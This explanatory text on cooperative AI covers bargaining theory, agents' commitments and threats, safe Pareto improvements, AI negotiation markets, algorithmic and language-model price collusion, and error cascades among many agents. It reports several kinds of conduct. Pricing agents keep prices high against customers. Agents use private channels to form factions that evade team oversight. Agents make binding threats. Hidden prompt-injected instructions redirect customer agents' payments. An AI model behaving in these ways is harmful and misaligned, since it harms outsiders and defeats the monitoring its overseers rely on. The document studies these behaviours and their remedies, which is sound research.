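In a *bargaining problem*, several agreements would leave both sides better off than no agreement, but the two sides disagree about which is best. For example, a buyer and a seller can both want a sale and still lose it by holding out for different prices. Most deals involve this problem, but the prisoner's dilemma doesn't. It has only one cooperative outcome, so two agents that decide to cooperate have nothing left to negotiate.

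### Sharing a computer

Suppose that two companies can share a powerful computer for one day, and that an AI agent negotiates for each. If the agents don't agree on how to divide the 24 hours, neither company gets any. The whole day is worth 10 to company 1 and 5 to company 2, in thousands of dollars, and every hour is equally useful. The companies can't pay each other. If they get u₁ and u₂, the possible deals are those with

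u₁/10 + u₂/5 ≤ 1.

The *disagreement point* (d₁, d₂) is what the two sides get if bargaining fails, which here is (0, 0). In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed choosing the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains,

(u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂).

If the companies use the whole day, u₂ = 5 − u₁/2, so the product is u₁(5 − u₁/2). It is highest at u₁ = 5, which gives each company 12 hours. Other principles lead to other divisions:

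| Principle | Hours for company 1 | Hours for company 2 | Value to each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash solution | 12 | 12 | 5 and 2.5 |
| Equal gains | 8 | 16 | 3.33 and 3.33 |
| Greatest total | 24 | 0 | 10 and 0 |

Company 2 has no reason to sign a deal that gives it nothing, but reasonable people could defend either equal hours or equal gains.

If agent 1 insists on the Nash solution and agent 2 insists on equal gains, they demand 12 and 16 hours. That is four more than the day has, so both companies get nothing. Each agent would do better by accepting the other's demand. If the agents swapped principles, they would ask for only 8 and 12 hours, leaving four unclaimed. The disagreement about fairness prevents a deal here because each agent holds the principle that favours its own company.

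If the companies could pay each other, company 1 could buy the whole day, and the total value would rise from the Nash solution's 7.5 to 10. The agents would then have to bargain over the price.

Theorists have tried to settle such disputes by listing properties that a fair principle should have. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) compares four well-known principles on five such properties, and none has all five. For instance, the Nash solution doesn't depend on the units in which each side measures its gains, but equal gains does. If company 2 counted in units of $500, its whole day would be worth 10, and "equal gains" would mean 12 hours each. However, under the Nash solution a side can end up worse off when the available deals improve, which can't happen under equal gains.

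### Agents with different norms

Stastny and colleagues studied what happens when developers train agents separately, each with a defensible idea of fairness. They call the resulting clash *normative disagreement*. In their simplest game, two agents repeatedly choose between a Bach concert and a Stravinsky concert, and get nothing unless they choose the same one:

| | Bach | Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
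| **Bach** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Bach gives the greatest total payoff, and Stravinsky gives equal payoffs. Tossing a coin between them gives average payoffs of 3 and 1.5, which have the highest product. Impartial principles can disagree here because the payoffs are asymmetrical. If they were symmetrical, say 3, 2 for Bach and 2, 3 for Stravinsky, every impartial principle would recommend the coin toss.

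Some of the agents learned using LOLA, the opponent-shaping method that produces cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. Others used a form of tit-for-tat that cooperates according to a chosen principle and punishes departures from it. In ordinary social dilemmas, agents from separate training runs typically cooperated with each other. In the bargaining games, such pairs did slightly worse than agents playing with their training partners if they shared a principle, and much worse if they didn't.

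A bargaining version of the Coin Game shows how this can go wrong. The agents earn the highest total reward by always collecting certain coins together, but one agent benefits more. The other can make up some of the difference by occasionally taking a coin for itself. An agent that cares about equality accepts that as fair, but an agent that cares only about the total may treat it as defection and punish it.

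Stastny and colleagues scored each pair on a scale from 0 (failure) to 1 (the best result under one of the principles). Pairs that shared a principle scored 0.82 or 0.95. One mismatched pairing scored 0.12, but the reverse pairing scored 0.92, probably because, as in the computer example, a mismatch does little damage when each agent's principle happens to favour the other.

They then built agents that could switch principles when they noticed a partner following a different one. Two such agents scored 0.91. But a flexible agent ends up following a stubborn partner's principle, much as the Q-learner gave in to the firm that never budged. If both companies make their agents stubborn for that reason, neither agent will switch, and the original problem returns.

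### Private information

The agents in these experiments knew each other's rewards. In real negotiations each side usually has to guess what a deal is worth to the other, and has a reason to mislead. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that this alone can prevent good deals. They considered one seller and one buyer who each know only their own valuation of an item. The valuations are independent, and the ranges of possible values overlap. Under these assumptions, no bargaining procedure can meet all of the following conditions:

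- the item changes hands whenever the buyer values it more;
- each side follows the strategy that serves it best, given the other's strategy;
- neither side expects to lose by taking part;
- no outsider subsidises the trade.

Suppose that each valuation is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100. The seller and the buyer each write down a price, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the average of the two. In the equilibrium that economists Chatterjee and Samuelson found, a seller with valuation s asks for ⅔s + 25, and a buyer with valuation b offers ⅔b + 8⅓. If the item is worth 40 to the seller and 60 to the buyer, the seller asks for 51.67 and the buyer offers 48.33. They don't trade, although any price between 40 and 60 would have benefited both.

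In this equilibrium a sale requires the buyer's valuation to exceed the seller's by at least 25, so about 44% of worthwhile trades fail. These trades have the least to gain, so their failure loses only about 16% of the benefit that all worthwhile trades would bring. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that no other procedure does better on average in this case. A subsidy could make every worthwhile trade happen, but it would have to average at least 16.67 per negotiation, which is as much as the trades themselves would be worth per negotiation.

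The theorem covers every procedure because a mediator could imitate any of them. Each side would tell the mediator its valuation, and the mediator would play the strategy that side would have played. A better protocol for AI agents therefore can't remove the problem, and neither can greater intelligence, since the theorem already assumes both sides play rationally.

Private information does not always prevent efficient trade. If the seller's valuation can only be 1 or 4 and the buyer's only 0 or 3, a fixed price of 2 produces every worthwhile trade. *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee, 2007) showed that private information prevents at most half of the possible gains when the seller's median valuation is below the buyer's.

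AI agents, unlike people, might also be able to let each other inspect their instructions. A seller's agent could then prove the lowest price it has been told to accept. But a seller who would accept 40 and expects the inspection could tell the agent 50.

### Committing first

Even with no secrets, each side can gain by making its demand impossible to withdraw. The standard illustration is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and each hopes that the other will swerve. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, use these payoffs:

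| | Dare | Swerve |
|---|---|---|
| **Dare** | −9, −9 | 5, 1 |
| **Swerve** | 1, 5 | 3, 3 |

If one driver visibly throws away the steering wheel, the other does best to swerve, getting 1 instead of −9, and the driver who committed gets 5. Similarly, an agent that irrevocably demands 23 hours on the shared computer leaves the other company a choice between one hour and none.

The danger is that both drivers throw away their steering wheels before either sees the other do it. Suppose a driver thinks the other will commit with probability q and otherwise swerve. Committing is worth 5 − 14q on average and swerving is worth 3 − 2q, so committing is better if q is below 1/6. If each driver mistakenly believes the other is that unlikely to commit, both will commit and lose 9, even though each chose sensibly given that belief.

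Waiting to learn more about the other side would correct such mistakes, but the advantage of moving first discourages waiting. AI agents may make this problem worse, because a program can act in milliseconds and its owner can make it hard to change. Other agents may also be able to read its code. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* points out that this transparency could make aggressive commitments more credible and so more tempting, but could also let agents verify each other's cooperative commitments.

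### Threats

An agent that demands 23 hours is only refusing to share a benefit. A threat goes further, because the other side will be worse off than if the two had never dealt with each other. Suppose company 1's agent threatens to cancel a separate contract between the companies unless it gets its way. Cancelling would cost company 1 1 and company 2 3. If company 2's agent believes the threat, the disagreement point moves from (0, 0) to (−1, −3), and the Nash solution now maximises

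(u₁ + 1)(u₂ + 3).

The result is 7.5 for company 1 and 1.25 for company 2, so company 1 gets 18 hours and company 2 gets 6, instead of 12 each. An agent that always accepts the Nash solution thus rewards others for finding ways to hurt it.

If company 2 refuses and company 1 carries out the threat, they end up with −1 and −3 instead of 5 and 2.5, a combined loss of 11.5. Once company 2 has refused, cancelling the contract gains company 1 nothing, so an agent free to reconsider would back down. A well-informed opponent would know this and ignore the threat. Company 1's agent therefore has to commit itself to carrying out the threat if it is to be believed.

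Company 2 can protect itself with a commitment of its own. If everyone knows that its agent never gives in to threats, nobody gains by threatening it. But if company 1's agent has already committed itself, or doesn't believe that company 2's agent will refuse, then company 2's agent refuses and company 1's agent carries out the threat. Both agents may be perfectly aligned, since each policy served its principal well until it was used against the other. Conflicts of this kind are a central concern of Clifton's research agenda.

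### Safe Pareto improvements

One proposed remedy is meant to make such collisions less harmful without settling who should win. A *Pareto improvement* is a change that makes at least one side better off and no side worse off. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) studied people who delegate a game to representatives and can jointly change the representatives' instructions beforehand. The change is *safe* if it leaves nobody worse off, however the representatives would have played without it.

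Ordinary compromises often lack this property. The two drivers could toss a coin to decide who swerves, which would give each 3 on average. But a driver who expects to get 5 without the toss will refuse, and both drivers may expect that.

Making a crash less harmful can backfire. Suppose a crash gives each driver a payoff of −2 instead of −9 and the other payoffs stay the same. Daring becomes more attractive, so in the equilibrium where both drivers randomise, each dares with probability 2/5 instead of 1/6. Crashes rise from 1 game in 36 to 4 in 25, and each driver's average payoff falls from 2.67 to 2.2.

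A safe Pareto improvement avoids this by changing all the payoffs together. In an example from Sauerberg and Oesterheld, the second driver has an extra action, Concede, which always gives the first driver 8 and the second 0. The second driver would never choose it, because swerving is always better. But the total of 8 is higher than the 6 available otherwise, so the drivers can use it in a contract. They agree to write down "dare" or "swerve" on paper, and then to act as the contract prescribes for each pair of words:

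| | "Dare" | "Swerve" |
|---|---|---|
| **"Dare"** | −2, −2 | 5, 3 |
| **"Swerve"** | 3, 5 | 4, 4 |

For example, if the first driver writes "dare" and the second writes "swerve", the second concedes and the first hands over 3 of the 8. If both write "dare", they crash with probability 5/12 and otherwise both swerve.

Every payoff v from the original game is now 0.5v + 2.5. This doesn't change the incentives, so drivers who randomise still dare with probability 1/6. Whoever would have won the original game should also win this one, and both drivers always get at least as much as before.

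The argument assumes that the players can make binding agreements and never choose an action when another would be better for them whatever the other player does. It also assumes that they play two games with the same structure in the same way, which *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) states as a formal assumption. Language models may not meet this last condition. Relabelling a public goods game as a community project changed how much o1-mini contributed, so a model might well write "dare" on paper more readily than it would risk a real crash.

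A suitable contract also has to exist. Without the Concede action, even payments between the drivers don't help, because every outcome except the crash already has the highest total payoff, 6. Sauerberg and Oesterheld solve this by bringing in an outsider. The drivers promise never to crash. If both write "dare", they instead pay the outsider 24 together, which leaves each of them with −9, the same as in a crash. An outsider who expects this to happen in 1 game out of 36 should pay up to 24/36, or about 0.67, for the promise, and the drivers share the money. This works when the players can replace a loss with a payment, but it is hard to see what payment to an outsider would hurt two countries as much as a war.

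The players may also disagree about which improvement to adopt, since there are often many. Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random games of each size from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9 actions. Allowing payments made safe improvements much more common, but it also tended to make choosing between them harder, because payments let one side gain at the other's expense. If the players can't agree on one, they play the original game and are no worse off. These results don't establish how often real conflicts allow such improvements, because real payoffs aren't random numbers.

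*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) builds the agreement into the agents' programs. Each program keeps its usual demand, but if the demands clash and both programs contain a renegotiation rule, the programs switch to an outcome that is better for both agents. For example, after a clash over the shared computer, each company might get four hours instead of none. The other 16 hours are wasted, but if a clash had no downside, the agents would have little reason to moderate their demands.

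### Language models that trade for people

This theory deals with commitments that few agents can yet make, but companies have begun to test agents in simpler negotiations. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market in which the company's model, Claude, traded on behalf of 69 employees, each with a budget of $100. In December 2025 Claude interviewed each employee about what they wanted to buy and sell, and at what prices. Claude agents then advertised the goods, haggled and closed deals on the office messaging system without consulting anyone.

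Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each employee had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. The employees exchanged goods according to the results of one of the all-Opus markets, in which the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

The table shows the estimated effect of having Opus instead of Haiku. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the choice of model had no effect.

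| Measure | Effect of Opus | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | +2.07 | 0.001 |
| Price received for the same item | +$2.68 | 0.030 |
| Price paid for the same item | −$2.45 | 0.015 |
| Chance that a listed item sold | +6.6 percentage points | 0.057 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | +0.2 | 0.378 |

The price differences are large for goods that cost about $20 on average. In one case, an Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for $65, while a Haiku agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. Anthropic cautions that the estimates may overstate the effect on prices if Opus was also better at finding promising trades.

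The employees mostly didn't notice the difference. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. When they ranked the results without knowing which model had acted for them, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's. That is the expected direction, but with so few people the difference could easily be chance.

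Telling an agent to bargain hard made no clear difference to the sale price. Items from sellers who gave this instruction sold for about $6 more, but these sellers had also set much higher asking prices. After Anthropic controlled for this, the gap shrank to about $1 and was no longer statistically significant. But an instruction to be tough is much weaker than a commitment, because the agent can still give way.

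Larger models don't always win. In Trust-and-Split, a small Qwen model trained on the game learned to exploit a much larger one. A company that trained its agent specifically to haggle might gain an advantage that customers couldn't detect from the agent's general ability.

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger simulation by Microsoft, with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses. All of them were artificial, so the study can't show whether users would notice a bad deal. Each customer and each business had its own agent. For example, a customer might want a particular Mexican dish from a restaurant with outdoor seating. The customer's agent had to find out which restaurants offered both, get a proposal and pay. The main measure was the value to customers of getting what they wanted, minus what they paid.

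When the system showed each agent the three most suitable businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. Agents did worse when they had to search for themselves, and worse still when the search returned more results. As the number of results grew from three to 100, customers' total benefit fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. More capable models generally did better, but the small open model GPT-OSS-20B beat GPT-4o in the restaurant market.

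The agents' main weakness was that they accepted offers too quickly. In a test with three identical businesses, they chose whichever one proposed first 60–100% of the time and hardly ever chose the one that proposed third. In bargaining, a buyer's disagreement point is usually the next-best offer, so an agent that pays before it has seen a second offer gives up its best argument for a lower price. Businesses would then gain more from answering quickly than from charging less.

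Some models were also easy to deceive. When businesses hid fake instructions for the customer's agent in their descriptions, GPT-4o and two small open models often sent all their payments to those businesses. Fake awards and reviews also deceived the two small models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all the manipulation. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and Sonnet 4.5's results suggest that better models may largely overcome this weakness.

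### From small trades to serious threats

A failed deal mattered little in either market. An employee whose agent didn't sell the bike kept it, and the agent could look for another buyer. No agent could harm another or bind itself to a demand, and Anthropic says it didn't make its market especially competitive or adversarial. The experiments therefore provide almost no evidence about how often agents would make threats, give in to them or carry them out.

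The employees' failure to notice their disadvantage may be more relevant to serious conflicts. They could compare results from four parallel markets and still didn't reliably prefer the better agent's work. A government negotiates a particular ceasefire only once, so it would have even more trouble telling whether a better AI adviser would have obtained better terms, though it would probably examine those terms far more closely than someone selling an old bike would.

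Researchers could study threats without high stakes by adding two features to a small market. Agents could make binding commitments, which others would see after a short delay, and they could pay to destroy part of another agent's reward. Repeating the experiment with stronger models would show whether commitments still collide when the agents are competent.

Such a market still couldn't reproduce how much leaders facing a war would have to lose. Anthropic's employees had little to lose, so they let their agents trade without supervision.

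## Collusion

*Collusion* is cooperation among some agents that harms others or defeats the purpose of the system they are in, though it may benefit the agents who cooperate. It is the clearest case of the concern raised earlier that skill at cooperating can hurt outsiders.

Suppose a town has two bakers, and a loaf costs 2 to bake. If both charge 3, 100 customers buy a loaf each day, and the bakers' combined profit is 100. If both charge 5, only 60 customers buy, but the combined profit rises to 180. Each baker could win customers from the other by charging a little less, so the bakers face a social dilemma, which they solve by both holding the price at 5. But the 60 remaining customers pay 120 more in total, which is more than the 80 the bakers gain, and the other 40 customers go without bread.

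Much like the bakers, the farmers Ann and Ben avoid a result that is worse for them both by agreeing to pump less water. Their restraint saves a well, but the bakers' restraint makes bread scarce.

Buyers can collude too. If all the customers refused to pay more than 3, the bakers would lose the 80 they had gained. This meets the definition of collusion because it harms the bakers, but the customers would gain more than the bakers lost. Whether collusion is bad overall therefore depends on everyone's gains and losses. Many experiments on cooperation, however, measure only the players' rewards, so if two opponent-shaping agents ran the bakeries and held the price at 5, the result would count as a success.

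### Sellers that learn to keep prices high

The best-known experiment on this is in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano et al., 2020). Two simulated firms sell similar products, and a separate Q-learning program sets each firm's price. In each round, each program chooses one of 15 prices, simultaneously with the other. The programs remember only the two prices from the previous round, so each has to learn what to do in 225 situations (15 × 15). They can't communicate, and they start with no information about the market.

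Each unit costs 1 to make. If the firms charge p₁ and p₂, firm 1 sells

q₁ = exp(8 − 4p₁) / [exp(8 − 4p₁) + exp(8 − 4p₂) + 1],

where the 1 stands for customers who buy from neither firm. In a single round, the Nash equilibrium is for both firms to charge about 1.47. A monopolist that owned both firms would charge about 1.93. If both firms charge 1.93 and one then drops to 1.66, the formula gives that firm about 22% more profit in the round and the other firm about 41% less. The firms therefore face a prisoner's dilemma in which charging a high price is the cooperative move.

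The programs begin by choosing prices at random and experiment less and less as time passes. Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each setting and normally ended a session when neither program's strategy had changed for 100,000 rounds. They measured the result with a profit index,

Δ = (π − πN) / (πM − πN),

where π is the average profit per firm, πN the profit in the one-round Nash equilibrium and πM the profit under monopoly. The index is 0 at the competitive level and 1 at the monopoly level. If competitive profit is 20, monopoly profit is 30 and the firms earn 28, the index is (28 − 20)/(30 − 20) = 0.8.

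With two identical firms the index averaged 0.85 in the main experiment. It remained well above 0 in most variations:

| Market | Average profit index |
|---|---|
| Two identical firms | 0.85 |
| Three firms | 0.64 |
| Four firms | 0.56 |
| Two firms with 100 possible prices | 0.70 |
| Two firms, one with a quarter of the other's costs | 0.71 |
| An extra firm that enters and leaves at random | Below 0.60 |
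| Two short-sighted firms (discount factor 0.35) | 0.16 |

The last figure is close to the competitive level, because the firms can't always choose the exact competitive price. Charging the next price up would give an index of about 0.12.

Calvano and colleagues then asked why neither program undercut the other. After the programs had settled on their prices, the researchers forced one to cut its price for a single round, then let both follow their learned strategies again. If both had been charging 1.78, the other program typically dropped its price to about 1.54, whatever the size of the original cut. Both prices then climbed back, in most cases within five to seven rounds. The forced cut reduced the discounted profits of the program that made it in more than 95% of cases, typically by 3–4%.

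This looks like punishment followed by forgiveness. Strategies that punish forever never appeared. Calvano and colleagues explain that each program sometimes tried a random price while learning, so an unforgiving pair would soon have been stuck in a price war. Two other results support their view that the programs punish each other. Programs without memory, which can't punish, priced almost competitively, and so did programs that gave little weight to future profits, for which later punishment hardly matters.

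### Three objections

One objection is that the programs take too long to learn. In one typical setting they needed about 850,000 rounds, which would take about eight years if firms changed their prices every five minutes. Calvano and colleagues reply that profits begin to rise much earlier, and that trading programs in financial markets could interact millions of times within days.

A firm could also train its program in a simulation before using it. An experiment tested how much of that training would carry over by giving trained programs new partners. The index fell from 0.85 to about 0.20, so most of what a program had learned worked only with its old partner. After more learning, the index recovered to somewhat below its original level, in less than a tenth of the time the original training took.

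**Whether pricing programs learn to collude depends on how they are set up.** *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) cites work in which Q-learning programs that experimented enough did not collude. When other researchers let short-sighted programs update their estimates for every price, not just the one they had chosen, prices fell to the competitive level, presumably because the updates reflected what a price cut would have earned. Calvano and colleagues tried 10,000 combinations of learning speed and experimentation, and the index was always between about 0.70 and 0.90, but experimentation eventually faded to nothing in every combination.

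Economists distinguish *genuine* collusion, in which the threat of retaliation keeps prices high, from *spurious* collusion, in which pricing programs haven't learned that undercutting is profitable. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) sets out conditions under which Q-learning firms get stuck at high prices because they stop experimenting before they learn the value of a price cut.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the original experiment with 1,024 pairs of programs. They found the same high prices and the same response to a price cut, but three further tests made them doubt that the response was a punishment:

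- They forced one program to *raise* its price. In 960 pairs the other program cut its price, just as it did after a price cut, although a rival's higher price is good for it.
- In 914 pairs, every one of the 225 situations eventually led back to the same prices or the same cycle of prices. The return to high prices would therefore have followed any disturbance.
- They calculated the best possible strategy against each program's fixed behaviour. It raised profits by 17.5% on average, so undercutting did pay if a firm went about it in the right way.

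Calvano's team had already found that nearly all situations led back to the same prices, and took this as a sign that the programs reliably restart cooperation. They also saw that after a small forced price cut, both prices fell further before they recovered. That further fall is hard to explain if prices simply drift back to where they were, but it makes sense as a punishment.

The two teams' figures on profitable deviations are harder to reconcile. In about half of the original sessions, neither program could have gained by changing its strategy, and the average loss from imperfect play was 0.2%. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso don't dispute those figures, but they trained most of their pairs of programs differently, for a fixed two million rounds with a restart every 10,000.

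Customers pay the same high price whether or not the threat of retaliation is real. But the price could last longer if the threat is real, because a clever competitor would then have a reason to keep its own price high instead of undercutting the others and bringing prices down.

### Petrol stations in Germany

Evidence from real markets is scarcer, because companies rarely reveal how their software sets prices. In the main study, the economists Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu (2024) examined petrol stations in Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. They didn't know which stations used it, so they looked for sudden changes in behaviour, such as more frequent price changes.

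Among stations that adopted the software, profit margins rose at those with local competitors but not at those without. Where two stations competed, margins rose only if both had adopted it. If the software had merely helped stations predict demand, margins should have risen at stations without competitors too, so this fits weaker competition better. The pattern can't show whether the programs punished price cuts or just failed to try them. The researchers also had to infer which stations used the software.

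Pricing software can also help customers. Fisher (2025), of the American Antitrust Institute, reports that supporters of the software argue it makes rents respond faster to the market, so tenants pay less in a downturn. In some theoretical models, better forecasts also tempt cartel members to undercut the cartel when they expect high demand.

### Language models as sellers

A language model can set prices without hundreds of thousands of rounds of practice. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put GPT-4 agents into almost the same market as Calvano's programs. Each run lasted 300 rounds. Before setting a price, each agent received a record of the last 100 rounds and its own notes from the previous round. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion. The agents couldn't talk to each other, and the researchers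 didn't tell them that the competitor was a computer.

The researchers tested two prompts, with 21 runs each. The first repeated that the agent should not undermine its profits, and the second included a reminder that a lower price could sell more units. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to higher prices and near-monopoly profits. The main results also held when the firms used different pricing agents, and with the newer GPT-5.2, so greater ability has not yet removed the problem.

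Agents with the profit-focused prompt wrote more often about avoiding price wars. To test whether this concern affected prices, Fish and colleagues rewound some runs and replaced an agent's notes with notes from another run that warned against a price war. The agent then set a substantially higher price. This is more direct evidence of a motive than researchers could get from human managers, whose thoughts they can't replace. But it doesn't show that the other agent would have started a price war.

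The size of the effect depends on the model. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1. With the profit-focused prompt, prices were above the competitive level in 76% of runs but above the monopoly level in only about 5%. With the other prompt, the average price was slightly below the competitive level.

When agents can talk, they may fix prices openly. *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a simulated auction in which sellers had an optional chat channel and were told only to maximise their own profit. Models from every major developer used the channel to agree on minimum prices, and one agent wrote "Let's set all asks at 63 next cycle". However, the prompt pushed them towards profit by telling each agent to act purely as an execution algorithm.

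Better alignment with the owners wouldn't lower these prices, and the companies that buy pricing agents have little reason to complain to the developer.

### Collusion inside a team

Agents can also collude when they are supposed to be on the same side. Safety schemes in which one AI system checks another assume that the two do not collude. In *COLOSSEUM*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested how readily language models form a faction within a team. They connect this concern with the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

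In one of their tasks, each agent represents a software engineer. The agents use a shared message board to discuss who should do what, and then each claims one job. The team scores points for the number and priority of the jobs it does, and loses points for high costs and for jobs that two agents claim.

Nakamura and colleagues gave two randomly chosen agents a private channel, without suggesting that they use it against the others. They tested 19 models and used two measures. GPT-5.4 rated the messages for collusion from 0 to 5. The pair's *advantage* measured how much closer the two agents came to their own best available results than the rest of the team did. A separate test added an instruction to maximise the pair's joint reward:

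| Compared with no private channel | Private channel only | Private channel and instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Models whose pair gained an advantage | 11 of 19 | 15 of 19 |
| Models whose messages scored at least 1 point higher | 2 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

With a private channel, the pair's advantage rose for 11 of 19 models, which is weak evidence of an effect because about half would show a gain by chance. On average, the channel raised the rating for collusive messages by a statistically significant 0.51 points. The pair's advantage rose by 0.31, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.52 to 1.19, so the channel may have had no effect on it. GPT-4.1 mini showed a significant gain in a longer test, but Nakamura and colleagues had picked it because its first result was high.

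Even the rise in collusive messages is open to question. In Nakamura and colleagues' example of unprompted collusion, one agent tells the other which job it will take and suggests that they avoid duplicates, which is what the team needs. On one of the rating scales, a score of 2 means mild coordination that could be normal cooperation. The channel also gave the pair an extra opportunity to talk, and the experiment can't separate the effect of that from the effect of secrecy.

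The results are clearer for agents instructed to collude. In a hospital simulation, factions that included the agent in charge of supplies achieved their aims more reliably than factions of ordinary departments. When factions were instructed to harm the team even to their own detriment, the team's loss rose from below 0.1 to between 0.16 and 0.30 on a normalised scale. But factions often agreed in writing to collude and then chose ordinary actions, which Nakamura and colleagues call "collusion on paper".

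### Remedies

Competition law mostly targets explicit agreements. Tech Policy Press' *Is the Next Antitrust Problem the Prompt to an AI Agent?* reports that in March 2024 the American competition authorities warned that hotel companies "cannot use algorithms to evade antitrust laws". That warning fits companies that coordinate through shared software, but how to apply it to Fish and colleagues' sellers is less clear, because they made no agreement and had innocent-sounding instructions.

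Calvano and colleagues suggest that an authority could audit a company's pricing program by demanding a copy and testing it in a simulated market, which it could never do with a human manager. But the dispute over their experiment shows how hard the results of such tests can be to interpret. A program that cuts its price after a rival does may be punishing the rival, or it may cut its price after any change.

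Monitoring messages has had better results in teams. Nakamura and colleagues had a language model read the private channel and post a report on the shared board if it found secret coordination. Across 40 paired runs with GPT-5.4 mini, this cut the advantage of a pair told to collude from 3.80 to 0.42. In another test, some agents spread a false claim that a colleague was unavailable. When the researchers gave every agent a reliable record of that colleague's schedule, the share of agents that believed the claim fell from 8 in 40 to none.

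**Limits on communication** would prevent open price-fixing like that in the LessWrong auction. They would not have affected the sellers in Calvano's or Fish's experiments, which could communicate only through their prices. They would also hinder teams of agents, which need to communicate to divide up the work.

**Varied models and partners** may reduce collusion among Q-learning programs. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired programs that had trained separately and stopped them from learning further, an index based on prices fell from 0.67 to 0.13. But Calvano's programs, which could keep learning, soon adapted to their new partners, so an authority would have to keep changing the pairs. Language models may not need a familiar partner to collude, since Fish and colleagues found high prices even when the firms used different agents. Nakamura and colleagues mostly tested teams of identical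 models, so their audit provides little evidence on whether mixed teams would collude less.

**Penalties** can remove the reason to collude if they depend on the harm. Suppose the two bakers face a fixed fine if an authority catches them. The fine is the same at a price of 4 as at 5, so if they collude at all, they may as well charge 5. Damages can instead depend on the overcharge. At a price of 5, the bakers gain 80 a day and their customers overpay by 120. If a court awards three times the overcharge, or 360, collusion is unprofitable once the chance of being caught is above 80/360, or about 22%. In a model by the economist Joseph Harrington, fixed fines alone don't change a cartel's long-run price, while higher damages and a greater chance of detection both lower it.

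Garra tested this idea on DeepSeek agents by subtracting expected damages from their profits. Prices under the profit-focused prompt fell close to the competitive level, and prices under the two prompts no longer differed significantly. A warning in the prompt reduced prices less and left them above the competitive level. In a real market, an authority would first have to estimate the competitive price.

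Adding a seller worked best, pushing prices under both prompts below the competitive level for a market with that extra seller. Random entry by another firm had a weaker effect on Calvano's programs, whose profits stayed well above the competitive level. Garra's results come from one inexpensive model in one simulated market. A real authority would also need to find a company willing to enter at such low prices.

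## Large populations of deployed agents

Most of the experiments described so far involved between two and ten agents, but companies already run thousands at a time. Even an increase from two firms to four made Calvano's pricing programs collude less successfully, so it is doubtful whether results from small groups predict what thousands of agents will do.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test in which groups of 10 to 80 Claude agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game. Each agent proposed changes to a shared program, and a change took effect only when an agent merged it. With two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the share of changes that were merged fell steeply as the groups grew, so a trial with only ten agents would have given much too favourable a picture of larger groups. Newer models merged most of their changes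 even in groups of 80, although every group's game was bad. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents achieved this merge rate mostly by staying out of each other's files, while Sonnet 5 agents achieved it even though they shared code.

### Crossing a threshold

A group can also change abruptly while each agent stays the same. Suppose an agent wrongly concludes that a supplier has gone bankrupt and tells its 20 contacts. Each contact believes the claim with probability 0.04, and any that do tell 20 contacts of their own. Each error then causes 20 × 0.04 = 0.8 more on average, and the expected total, including the first, is

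1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + … = 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5.

If the probability is 0.06, each error causes 1.2 more, and the sum has no limit:

| Probability of passing on the error | Further errors per error | Expected total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.4 | 1.7 |
| 0.04 | 0.8 | 5 |
| 0.045 | 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.049 | 0.98 | 50 |
| 0.06 | 1.2 | No limit |

More contacts can have the same effect without the agents becoming more gullible. If the probability stays at 0.04 but each agent has 30 contacts instead of 20, each error again causes 1.2 more on average. In a laboratory test with eight agents, each has only seven contacts, so an error causes at most 0.28 more on average and the expected total is below 1.4. The same agents could therefore look safe in the laboratory but spread errors widely once deployed.

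Even above the threshold, most errors die out, because the first few agents may happen to convince nobody. At 0.06, the chance of dying out is the solution below 1 of

q = (0.94 + 0.06q)²⁰,

which is about 0.67. Three test runs in a row would all end harmlessly about 30% of the time.

The model assumes that all agents have the same number of contacts and are equally likely to accept an error, that no agent corrects an error, and that there are always new agents to tell. The last assumption is false for any real population. If contacts are random and each error initially causes 1.2 more on average, an error that doesn't die out early reaches about 31% of the agents before too few new ones are left to keep it spreading.

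The model also assumes that agents decide independently, which is doubtful for copies of the same AI model. Anthropic found that 18 of 30 agents working on an early version of the game chose exactly the same name for a branch of the program. In another experiment, agents sent a shared system far more job requests than it could handle. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117.

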